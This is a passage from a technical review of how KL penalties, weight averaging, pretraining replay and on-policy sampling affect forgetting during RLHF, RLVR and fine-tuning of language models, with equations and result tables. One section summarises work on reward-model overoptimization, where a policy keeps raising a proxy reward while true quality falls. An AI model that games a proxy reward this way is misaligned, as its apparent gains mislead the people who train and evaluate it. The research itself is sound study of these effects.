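PPO-ptx worked much better. Its objective adds a term for predicting ordinary text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

Here z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. For each small batch, the training code computes the PPO gradient, then the gradient for the pretraining passages. It multiplies the second gradient by γ and adds it to the first before updating the weights. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8, which worked at every model size from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Much larger values lowered the reward.

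The method doubled the training time because the researchers used eight pretraining passages for every response the policy generated. With only four, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse as training went on. Early tests with 32 produced better human ratings but took several times as long.

With examples in the prompt, the largest PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2, beat it on HellaSwag, and recovered about three-quarters of the plain PPO model's losses on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered less. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, plain PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The SFT model scored only 15.8, so much of the loss from GPT-3's score may come from SFT. On SQuADv2, PPO-ptx scored 59.9, above plain PPO's 43.7 but still below GPT-3's 64.3.

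Labelers liked the PPO and PPO-ptx models about equally, but the pretraining text added in PPO-ptx undid some of what RLHF had taught. With a question-and-answer prompt, 75% of the largest PPO model's answers on TruthfulQA were both truthful and informative, compared with 69% for PPO-ptx. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 52% for PPO and 29% for PPO-ptx.

The protection also weakened as training went on. The researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, and its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below them.

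Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data distribution is critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities. Their comparison supports this, but it changed more than the text. The added term can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(z)]=-H(D_{\mathrm{pretrain}})-\mathrm{KL}(D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

where H is the entropy of the pretraining text, which training can't change. Maximizing the term therefore minimizes a forward KL, from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy. GPT-3 learned to imitate that same distribution, so the term is roughly a forward KL from GPT-3, averaged over pretraining text.

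The researchers in effect compared a reverse KL penalty on customer prompts with an approximately forward KL penalty on internet text. The second preserved far more of the model's skills. This is strong evidence against relying on the standard penalty to keep skills, but not against KL penalties in general. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the text and how much from the direction of the KL.

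### Averaging weights instead

InstructGPT's regressions mix the effects of SFT and PPO. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) avoided this by comparing each model with the instruction-tuned model it started from. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, partly because its pretraining data are public. They first fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then trained it to be helpful and harmless using a learned reward model.

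The main runs used repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to imitate those responses. The next round started from the fine-tuned model. This method still trains the model on its own samples against a reward model, but it has no KL term unless the researchers added something to serve the same purpose.

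They followed three groups of benchmarks as training progressed:

| Skill | Benchmarks | Course as the reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | ARC Easy and Challenge, RACE, PIQA | Improved at first, then fell |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, DROP | Fell throughout |
| Translation | WMT 2014 French to English | Fell throughout |

A single measurement can therefore miss a loss of skill. A developer who tested only common sense early in the run would have seen no alignment tax, even though reading and translation were already getting worse. The early rise in the common sense score also suggests that RLHF made the model better at answering such questions before the damage outweighed the gain, so the model may have lost some skill even if a benchmark score has only returned to its starting value.

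Lin and colleagues tried a range of remedies: stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training low-rank adapters, and penalizing the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs. All of them reduced forgetting, and all of them reduced the reward as well. The best trade-off almost always came from a much simpler method, averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF:

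$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,$$

where θ₀ is the model before RLHF, θ is the model after it, and α is between 0 and 1.

They then tested the standard penalty in PPO, with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values partly reduced forgetting, but averaging kept clearly more of the old skills for a given reward. This is direct evidence from RLHF that the penalty helps preserve skills but lowers reward more than necessary.

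The comparison favors averaging in one respect, because three values of β spanning a factor of four cover only a short stretch of the trade-off. Each value of β needs its own training run, whereas a developer who already has two sets of weights can try any number of values of α without further training. A wider range of β might have produced a better curve, although the penalty's results would have had to improve a good deal to match those of averaging.

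Averaging also moves the model back toward its starting point and probably lowers the KL between them. The success of averaging is therefore compatible with the idea that closeness preserves skills, but it challenges the assumption that a penalty during training is a good way to get that closeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that different tasks share features, especially in a network's lower layers, and that averaging gives the model a more varied set of these features. In support of this, they found that averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. A penalty during training does not combine two finished models in this way.

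They also tested a version of InstructGPT's remedy by replaying pretraining text during RLHF. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension, and did worse on common sense and translation. The replayed text was about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data, so it may have contained too little of what some skills depend on. Pretraining text thus protects skills better than customer prompts do, but replaying a small random sample of it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps them.

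### KL penalties in supervised fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 add a reverse-KL penalty to SFT. They are further from RLHF than the experiments above, because SFT trains on fixed responses rather than the model's own samples, but they test the penalty where forgetting is severe.

*Towards Continual Learning* used Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers trained it on worked solutions to questions about financial reports (FinQA) and on science questions, with three KL coefficients for each dataset. They tested five skills the model already had: graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and following instructions (IFEval).

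| Training | KL coefficient | New task | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Average of the five old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 58.1 | 59.7 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 85.8 | 78.0 |
| FinQA | 0 | 73.4 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| FinQA | 0.001 | 73.4 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 43.5 | 24.4 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| FinQA | 0.01 | 71.3 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 42.0 | 17.7 | 26.6 | 21.3 |
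| FinQA | 0.1 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7 | 46.5 | 55.0 | 93.5 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 51.9 | 64.3 |

On FinQA, the two smaller coefficients made almost no difference. The largest was worse overall than no penalty. The model learned less about finance, and its scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions fell much further, with coding reaching zero. GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores were two to four points higher than without a penalty, but still far below where they started. In the science runs, raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the score on the new task by 5.8 points and raised coding by 17, but the average of the old skills rose by less than two. This comparison included no science run without a penalty,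 so it doesn't show how much effect the smallest coefficient had.

The FinQA scores are too low for lost knowledge alone to explain them. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the fine-tuned models scored between 7% and 14%. They must often have failed to give a recognizable answer. The paper also reports that models fine-tuned this way often stop writing code that compiles or using the requested format. Developers still need to prevent this kind of failure, but it may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

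Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, got more encouraging results with larger coefficients. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, on mathematics and programming problems. They then measured how much each model's scores changed on tests of alignment, including refusing harmful requests, avoiding falsehoods, disagreeing with a mistaken user, and following instructions. With two models, two training tasks and many measures, they had 112 comparisons for each coefficient.

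| KL coefficient | Average change, in percentage points | Measures that clearly shifted | Measures equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

"Equivalent" here means that the change was within five points in either direction, according to a statistical test. The remaining measures were too noisy to classify. With a coefficient of 0.5, the penalty cut the average change by about half. Individual measures did not always improve steadily as the coefficient rose, and each setting had only one training run.

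Most of these measures concern behavior rather than skill, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model keeps its ability to translate or do arithmetic. The average also counts improvements and losses alike. A penalty pulls the model back toward its old behavior in both cases, and Elcock and colleagues found that it reduced some beneficial changes too. A strong penalty can also slow learning, so the change at 0.5 may be smaller partly because the model had learned less of the new task.

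Even the strongest penalty preserved the original behavior less well than RLVR did on the same tasks. The RLVR runs used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The two coefficients multiply different losses, so they are not directly comparable, but one this small is unlikely to explain the difference by itself.

Both penalties compared the fine-tuned and reference models' next-token predictions on fixed training solutions, not on samples from the model being trained. Elcock and colleagues computed the KL over the full vocabulary at each position of those solutions. *Towards Continual Learning* describes its penalty as a KL "over the response tokens", and the responses in its training setup are also fixed worked solutions. Neither penalty therefore measures what happens when the fine-tuned model generates its own text. In RLHF, the penalty is evaluated on text that the policy produces, so a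 failure of KL-penalized SFT is weak evidence that the penalty would fail there too.

SFT also sets the penalty a harder task. Suppose the training data always have the same token at some position, and the starting model gives that token probability p₀. If the fine-tuned model could choose its probability p freely, minimizing the SFT loss plus λ times the reverse KL would give

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}=\frac{1}{\lambda p}.$$

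The left side is the change in the token's log-odds. If the starting probability is 1%, the optimum at λ = 0.1 is 99.6%, so the penalty hardly restrains the model. At λ = 0.5, the optimum is 45%. Real runs stop before reaching the optimum, and the penalty can slow their progress towards it, but the calculation helps explain why coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 had no effect on FinQA and why Elcock and colleagues saw a large effect only at 0.5.

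### Whether better settings would help

Defenders of the penalty can object that these experiments used the wrong β, a poor estimator or the wrong prompts. All four studies varied β, though over very different ranges. Ouyang and colleagues raised it to as much as 100 times their normal value, which lowered the reward, so a badly chosen β is unlikely to explain their result. The objection is stronger against Lin and colleagues, who tried three values within a factor of four, and against *Towards Continual Learning*, which stopped at 0.1. On FinQA, however, the average score on the old skills was already falling as β rose, so there is little reason to expect a recovery at 0.5.

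The sweeps did not vary the KL estimator, but the estimator is very unlikely to be the problem in most of them. Ouyang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues put the log-ratio in the reward, which gives the correct gradient for reverse KL. Elcock and colleagues computed the divergence exactly at each position.

The estimator could matter more in *Towards Continual Learning*, because the usual shortcuts assume that the policy sampled the tokens. If code applies the simplest estimator, k1, to a token y from a fixed response, the loss becomes

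$$-\log\pi(y)+\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}=-(1-\lambda)\log\pi(y)-\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the "penalty" only shrinks the SFT loss slightly and exerts no pull toward the base model. That would fit the negligible effects at 0.001 and 0.01, but not the sharp decline at 0.1, because shrinking the loss by a tenth should have changed very little. Computing the KL over the full vocabulary avoids this problem.

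The most serious of the three objections concerns the choice of prompts. None of the sweeps varied it, and two other results suggest that it matters a great deal. Adding pretraining text restored most of what InstructGPT had lost, and in the Qwen3 chat experiments described earlier, forward KL on old mathematics prompts prevented much of the loss in mathematics. But both methods use text from outside the new training task, so a developer who adopts them has accepted that the standard RLHF penalty, applied only to the prompts in the RLHF run, is not enough.

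## The case that training on the model's own samples does the work

In RLHF and RLVR, a model learns from responses it wrote itself. Some researchers think this, rather than the KL penalty, is the main reason reinforcement learning damages old skills less than SFT does. If they are right, a model trained without the penalty (β = 0) should keep most of its skills, and adding the penalty should help little. Elcock and colleagues' results fit this view, since RLVR with β = 0.005 disturbed their models' behavior less than SFT with β = 0.5.

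### Why the model moves so little

Suppose each possible response to a prompt has its own logit. A policy-gradient step without a penalty changes the logit of response y in proportion to the first expression below, where r̄ is the policy's average reward. An SFT step on a fixed response y* changes it in proportion to the second.

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{1}[y=y^*]-\pi(y).$$

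Because of the factor π(y), reinforcement learning hardly changes the logit of a response the model almost never gives, so it mostly moves probability among responses the model already gives. SFT, by contrast, raises the logit of its target response y* most when the model would almost never have written it.

The total size of the push also differs. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and a fraction p of the model's responses are correct. The absolute changes in the first expression then add up to 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and 0.02 when it is right 99% of the time. Training on a prompt therefore has little effect once the model has learned it. For SFT the total is 2(1 − π(y*)). Any particular text of a few hundred tokens has a probability close to zero, so this total starts near 2, and SFT goes on to teach the wording even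 if the model already answers the question correctly in its own words.

Real training is more complicated than this calculation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises the total at 99% accuracy from 0.02 to about 0.2, and the Adam optimizer rescales every step. The calculation gives a reason to expect the model to change little on the training prompts, but only experiments can show whether it keeps its other skills.

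### Gains and losses in language models

The main experiments come from *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026). They used four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model learned one of three target tasks: following explicit instructions (IFEval), answering knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving Countdown arithmetic puzzles. All the reinforcement learning was RLVR, with a reward of 1 or 0.

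They describe each run with two numbers. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the target task. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on M other tasks:

$$\text{drop}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[A(\pi_0,T_j)-A(\pi,T_j)\big],$$

where A(π, T) is the accuracy of policy π on task T and π₀ is the starting model. The other tasks were the two remaining target tasks, the MATH competition problems, and two sets of prompts that test safety. A negative drop means that the model improved on them.

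For SFT, the researchers used correct responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. The GRPO runs used five responses per prompt and a β of 0.05. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, weights each response by its own reward without comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. Every run went through the training data twice. The table gives the results for the two larger models, in percentage points.

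| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
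| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On IFEval, SFT improved both models more than GRPO did, so GRPO may have caused a smaller drop partly because it changed the models less. That can't explain the difference on Countdown, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT with no drop elsewhere. However, the drop is an average over five tasks, so a drop near zero could still include a loss on one task offset by a gain on another.

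Lowering the SFT learning rate did not close the gap. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a tenth of its usual value, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten passes through the data.

They also tested conversation, which is closer to what RLHF is for. On AlpacaEval, which here measures how often a model's reply beats GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training. After GRPO, its win rate was between 41.2% and 43.1%, depending on the target task. After SFT, it was 23.5% when the target task was IFEval, 11.6% for MMLU and 0% for Countdown. The Countdown model probably won no comparisons because it had started to answer every request as if it were an arithmetic puzzle. A developer might be able to reverse that more easily than a loss of knowledge.

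### Removing the penalty

All of these GRPO runs included a KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues repeated them without it (β = 0). The trade-off between gain and drop stayed about the same for every model and task except Llama models trained on IFEval.

GRPO also caused the most forgetting in the Llama models when they were trained on IFEval. Training on MMLU and Countdown caused almost no forgetting with or without the penalty, so there was little for the penalty to prevent. IFEval is also the closest of the three tasks to ordinary RLHF, because its prompts ask for open-ended writing that has to follow an explicit rule. The ablation is good evidence that RLVR on questions with short, checkable answers can do without the penalty, but weaker evidence that RLHF can, since the penalty seems to have helped in the runs most like RLHF.

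### How fresh the samples need to be

If training on a model's own samples protects its skills, SFT on those samples should protect them too. Chen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Self-SFT. Before training, the model generated five responses to each prompt. They discarded the incorrect responses and used the rest for ordinary SFT.

Self-SFT still caused severe forgetting. The smallest Llama model dropped 34.6 points after learning MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO. With Countdown, the three drops were 25.3, 24.2 and −0.6. With IFEval, Self-SFT caused much less forgetting than SFT, with a drop of 6.9 instead of 26.2, but GRPO's drop was only 1.6.

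This result fits poorly with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. According to its lemma, the starting model's correct responses follow the always-correct distribution closest to that model, and in the paper's digit task, SFT on labels from such a distribution caused the least forgetting. One likely reason for the difference is that a digit has only ten possible labels, so a modest number of samples represents the distribution well. Five essays are a tiny sample of all the essays a model might write, and SFT pushes the model toward those five in particular.

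Chen and colleagues then had the two Qwen models write new responses at the start of every epoch (one pass through the prompts). They trained the models with this method, called Iterative-SFT, on IFEval and MMLU until accuracy matched that of SFT on the larger model's responses. This caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. The method used the plain SFT loss, with no KL penalty, no advantages and no training on wrong answers. Of their experiments, this one most directly supports the claim that the source of the data matters more than the algorithm.

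But Iterative-SFT also trains on each response only once, while Self-SFT trains on each one twice, so some of the benefit could come from less repetition. Drawing new samples from the starting model at every epoch would separate the two explanations.

The samples don't have to come from the model's exact current state. In another test, the researchers saved the responses from a GRPO run and used them for SFT on a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. This is useful because generating responses in one large batch per epoch is more efficient than stopping to generate them at every step.

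### Whether the weighting of responses explains it

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* agrees that the KL penalty is secondary but offers a different explanation, based on how reinforcement learning weights each response. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best value by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT but was 48.3% after GRPO. But SFT used a learning rate ten times as high, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

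To explain the result, the researchers define the forgetting risk of an update g as

$$R(g)=g^{\top}Fg,$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix of the old tasks. F is large in directions where a small change to the weights has a large effect on the probabilities of the old answers. Their theorem compares the average risk of a reinforcement learning update with that of an SFT update for the same prompt:

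$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(g_{\mathrm{RL}})\big]=\mathrm{Var}[r]\;R(g_{\mathrm{SFT}})+\mathcal{E}.$$

For a single response, the policy gradient is (r − b)∇log π, where r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and r − b is the advantage. The risk is quadratic in the gradient, so it scales with (r − b)². When b is the average reward, this averages to the variance of the reward, which is at most 1/4 for rewards between 0 and 1. On this account, reinforcement learning makes smaller changes in the directions that matter to old tasks.

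This argument depends heavily on the error term 𝓔 being small. The coefficient of R(g_SFT) reduces to the variance alone only if the gradient of a response the model wrote poses about the same risk as the gradient of the reference answer. According to the paper, the error is small when the policy is already reasonably accurate. But the on-policy view is that these two gradients have different effects, and any such difference is part of the error in the theorem.

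Applying the theorem to GRPO is also a problem, because GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. The squared advantages in a group then average to 1 whatever the variance is, so the protective factor cancels. In the paper's results, GRPO still forgot about as little (2.3 points) as RLOO (2.1 points), a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Chen and colleagues offer their REINFORCE runs as evidence against the explanation that reward variance protects old skills. REINFORCE has no baseline, so the factor multiplying the risk is the average of r², which for a right-or-wrong reward is p instead of p(1 − p). On a prompt the model gets right 99% of the time, this makes the factor a hundred times as large. If the explanation were correct, REINFORCE should cause far more forgetting, but it caused none on MMLU and Countdown.

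The IFEval results are less clear. With Llama, REINFORCE gained about as much as GRPO but had more than twice the drop. With Qwen, it had a drop of 2.9 points for a gain of only 5.7, a larger drop per point gained than SFT, which had a drop of 5.6 for a gain of 24.2. Subtracting a baseline, as GRPO does, changes the noise in the policy gradient but not its average, so REINFORCE may have lost more because noisy updates move the weights in directions unrelated to the task. Fresh samples seem to provide most of the protection in these experiments, but a good advantage estimate probably helps on some tasks.

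### Recipes without a KL term

Like GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, *Terminal-RSI* (2026) leaves out the KL penalty. It uses PPO with clipping to train agents to work in a computer terminal.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on terminal tasks, using automatic tests as the reward. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but the overall reward was lower than in runs without one. They left the penalty out and tried to stabilize training in three ways that don't involve the starting model: they sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, computed the model's final layer at higher precision, and ignored tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the software that generated the responses and the software that trained on them.

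One reason to drop the penalty is that it lowers reward. Lambert cites two others, faster learning and more reliable rewards. Without the penalty, the policy can also explore solutions that the reference would rarely try. Dropping it also saves the memory and compute that the reference model uses. A second copy of a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it has to score every response. TMax trains on 256 responses per step, each up to 65,536 tokens long, so the reference may have to process up to 16.8 million tokens per step.

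These are good reasons, but they don't concern retention. A developer who wants the best terminal agent may sensibly drop a penalty that lowers reward, even if it would have preserved some of the model's French. The popularity of β = 0 shows that the penalty is often not worth the lost reward on the target task, but it doesn't show that models keep their other skills without it.

In the TMax results, the 9-billion-parameter model improved after training without a KL penalty, from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME competition mathematics. These gains are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about distant skills such as translation, because the model could use the terminal in both tests and the skills tested are therefore close to the one it was learning.

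Ivison and colleagues also found that SFT lowered the same model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, from 41.9% to 35.5% with their own data and to 31.3% with a larger mixture. Reinforcement learning raised it to 57.2%. These results fit the on-policy view, but the quality of the SFT data may be the real cause of the drop. About half of the examples in their own set were failed attempts, and they suspect that weak teacher models wrote much of the larger mixture.

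### Learned rewards and longer runs

Most of the evidence for the on-policy view comes from training with verifiable rewards, which stop changing the model once it answers correctly. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so it keeps moving the model toward whichever response scores highest.

GRPO can amplify small differences in reward model scores. If it samples two responses and the reward model scores them 2.00 and 2.01, standardizing the scores gives advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for a wrong answer and a right one. A checker would give two correct answers the same score.

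Sampling from the current policy doesn't prevent this drift, because the samples change along with the policy. Each training step starts from where the last one left the model, and nothing in the process pulls it back toward the starting model. Even in Chen and colleagues' own simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, on-policy training began to lose the old behavior when the new target was far away.

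Experiments with learned rewards confirm that on-policy data isn't enough by itself. InstructGPT's PPO stage trained on the model's own samples and also used a KL penalty, but the largest model was still much worse than GPT-3 at translation. Lin and colleagues' main runs are an even closer comparison because they repeatedly fine-tuned on the best of 32 responses, which is almost the same procedure as Iterative-SFT but with a learned reward in place of a checker. These runs steadily eroded reading comprehension and translation, while Iterative-SFT caused little or no forgetting.

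The strength of the selection may explain much of the difference. If no scores tie, choosing the best of n responses produces a distribution whose reverse KL from the original is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 2.5 nats for n = 32. Keeping only the correct responses to a prompt that the model gets right half the time moves the distribution by 0.69 nats. Once the model always answers correctly, filtering for correctness has no further effect, whereas choosing the best of 32 can demand another 2.5 nats in the next round. The tests differed as well, since Chen and colleagues did not measure translation or reading comprehension.

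Other RLHF runs without a penalty had mixed results. The Qwen3 models lost some of their mathematical skill during chat training, while the LLaMA model with low-rank adapters kept nearly all of its factual accuracy through a short run.

Few studies directly compare training with and without the KL penalty, partly because researchers working with learned rewards tend to keep it in every run. *REBEL* (2024), for example, compares several algorithms for training a summarization model and gives PPO, REINFORCE and the other online methods the same KL coefficient of 0.05. Such a comparison can rank the algorithms, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without the penalty.

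The length of training also limits the evidence. Chen and colleagues' runs lasted roughly 190 to 310 updates, if their batch sizes count prompts. The TMax runs usually lasted 500 steps, and the team kept the checkpoint that scored best on Terminal-Bench Lite, so the TMax results don't measure what a model loses if training continues after a collapse begins.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* reports a longer test, with seven tasks. Removing the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.01, lowered average accuracy on those tasks by only half a point, but the effect on general benchmarks was less consistent. These benchmarks included MMMU, which tests college-level questions with images, and POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture.

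| Benchmark | Reasoning before answering | Before training | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Yes | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU | No | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | No | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE | Yes | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE | No | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

When the model reasoned before answering, the version trained without the penalty lost 12.4 points on POPE, while the version trained with it gained 1.9. When the model answered directly, the version without the penalty scored higher. That version could probably still recognize objects, but its written reasoning led to wrong answers. The researchers also had to restart the unpenalized runs from earlier checkpoints several times during the last three tasks, so instability may have caused some of the damage. Even so, the penalty seems to have prevented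 damage that training on the model's own samples did not, and accuracy on the seven training tasks showed almost no sign of that damage.

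## Whether benchmark losses follow KL from the reference

Developers can't test every skill after every run, and the benchmarks they do run can miss a loss, as the damage to POPE scores shows. If a single curve related KL to benchmark loss for every algorithm, task and model, a developer could set a KL limit before training and estimate the harm to skills that have no benchmark. The best evidence for such a curve comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' fits, which had an R² of 0.96 in a toy task and 0.71 in language models. But in other experiments, runs with similar KL had very different benchmark losses.

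### Older curves of reward against KL

The first curves of this kind came from RLHF and plotted reward rather than skill. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of reverse KL from the starting policy. Different models gave roughly parallel lines when trained and evaluated with the same reward models.

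A short calculation explains the square root. Suppose training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(εr) and rescales, as the optimum under a KL penalty does with ε = 1/β. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the starting policy, then for small ε

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\approx\varepsilon\sigma^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\sigma^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

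Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the KL. This reweighted policy gains the most reward possible at its KL, which is consistent with a guess by Bai and colleagues that the line might be an upper bound. They suggested using the relation to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward.

They reported benchmark results separately and found that their training improved scores on almost all the language benchmarks they used. KL and benchmark scores therefore rose together, whereas many of InstructGPT's benchmark scores fell. A single curve relating benchmark losses to KL would have to fit both sets of results.

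Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, asked how true quality changes with KL. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human labelers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

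where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the score returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b). In terms of KL, the policy has lost its whole gain in quality by the time it has gone e², or about 7.4, times as far as the peak.

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, needed a different formula from reinforcement learning, so even reward did not follow the same curve in KL for both methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula predicted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length moved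 the curve but did not prevent overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the coefficient. A penalty made the score level off earlier, much like stopping the run early. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers said the result was sensitive to hyperparameters and they were less confident in it.

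If benchmark scores behaved the same way, stopping training earlier would protect the model's skills as well as the penalty does. But the gold model scores the responses that the policy is being trained to improve, so these curves don't show what happens to the policy's other skills, such as French.

Two later RLHF experiments show that KL can predict even reward poorly. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested a method that spreads the reward over a response's tokens, and this method earned more reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every KL. The ordinary RLHF run also moved too far from the reference and then came part of the way back, so it passed through some KL values twice. When *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varied β, reward did not rise steadily with the final KL, which the researchers attribute to noise in training.

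### Forgetting against KL

Chen and colleagues tested the relation between KL and forgetting in their two smallest models. They estimated forward KL from the starting model using 100 examples from the evaluation set. In the table, the drop is the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. Self-SFT trains on the starting model's own correct responses, SFT on a larger model's, and GRPO on fresh samples with verifiable rewards.

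| Model and target task | Self-SFT KL | Self-SFT drop | SFT KL | SFT drop | GRPO KL | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
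| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

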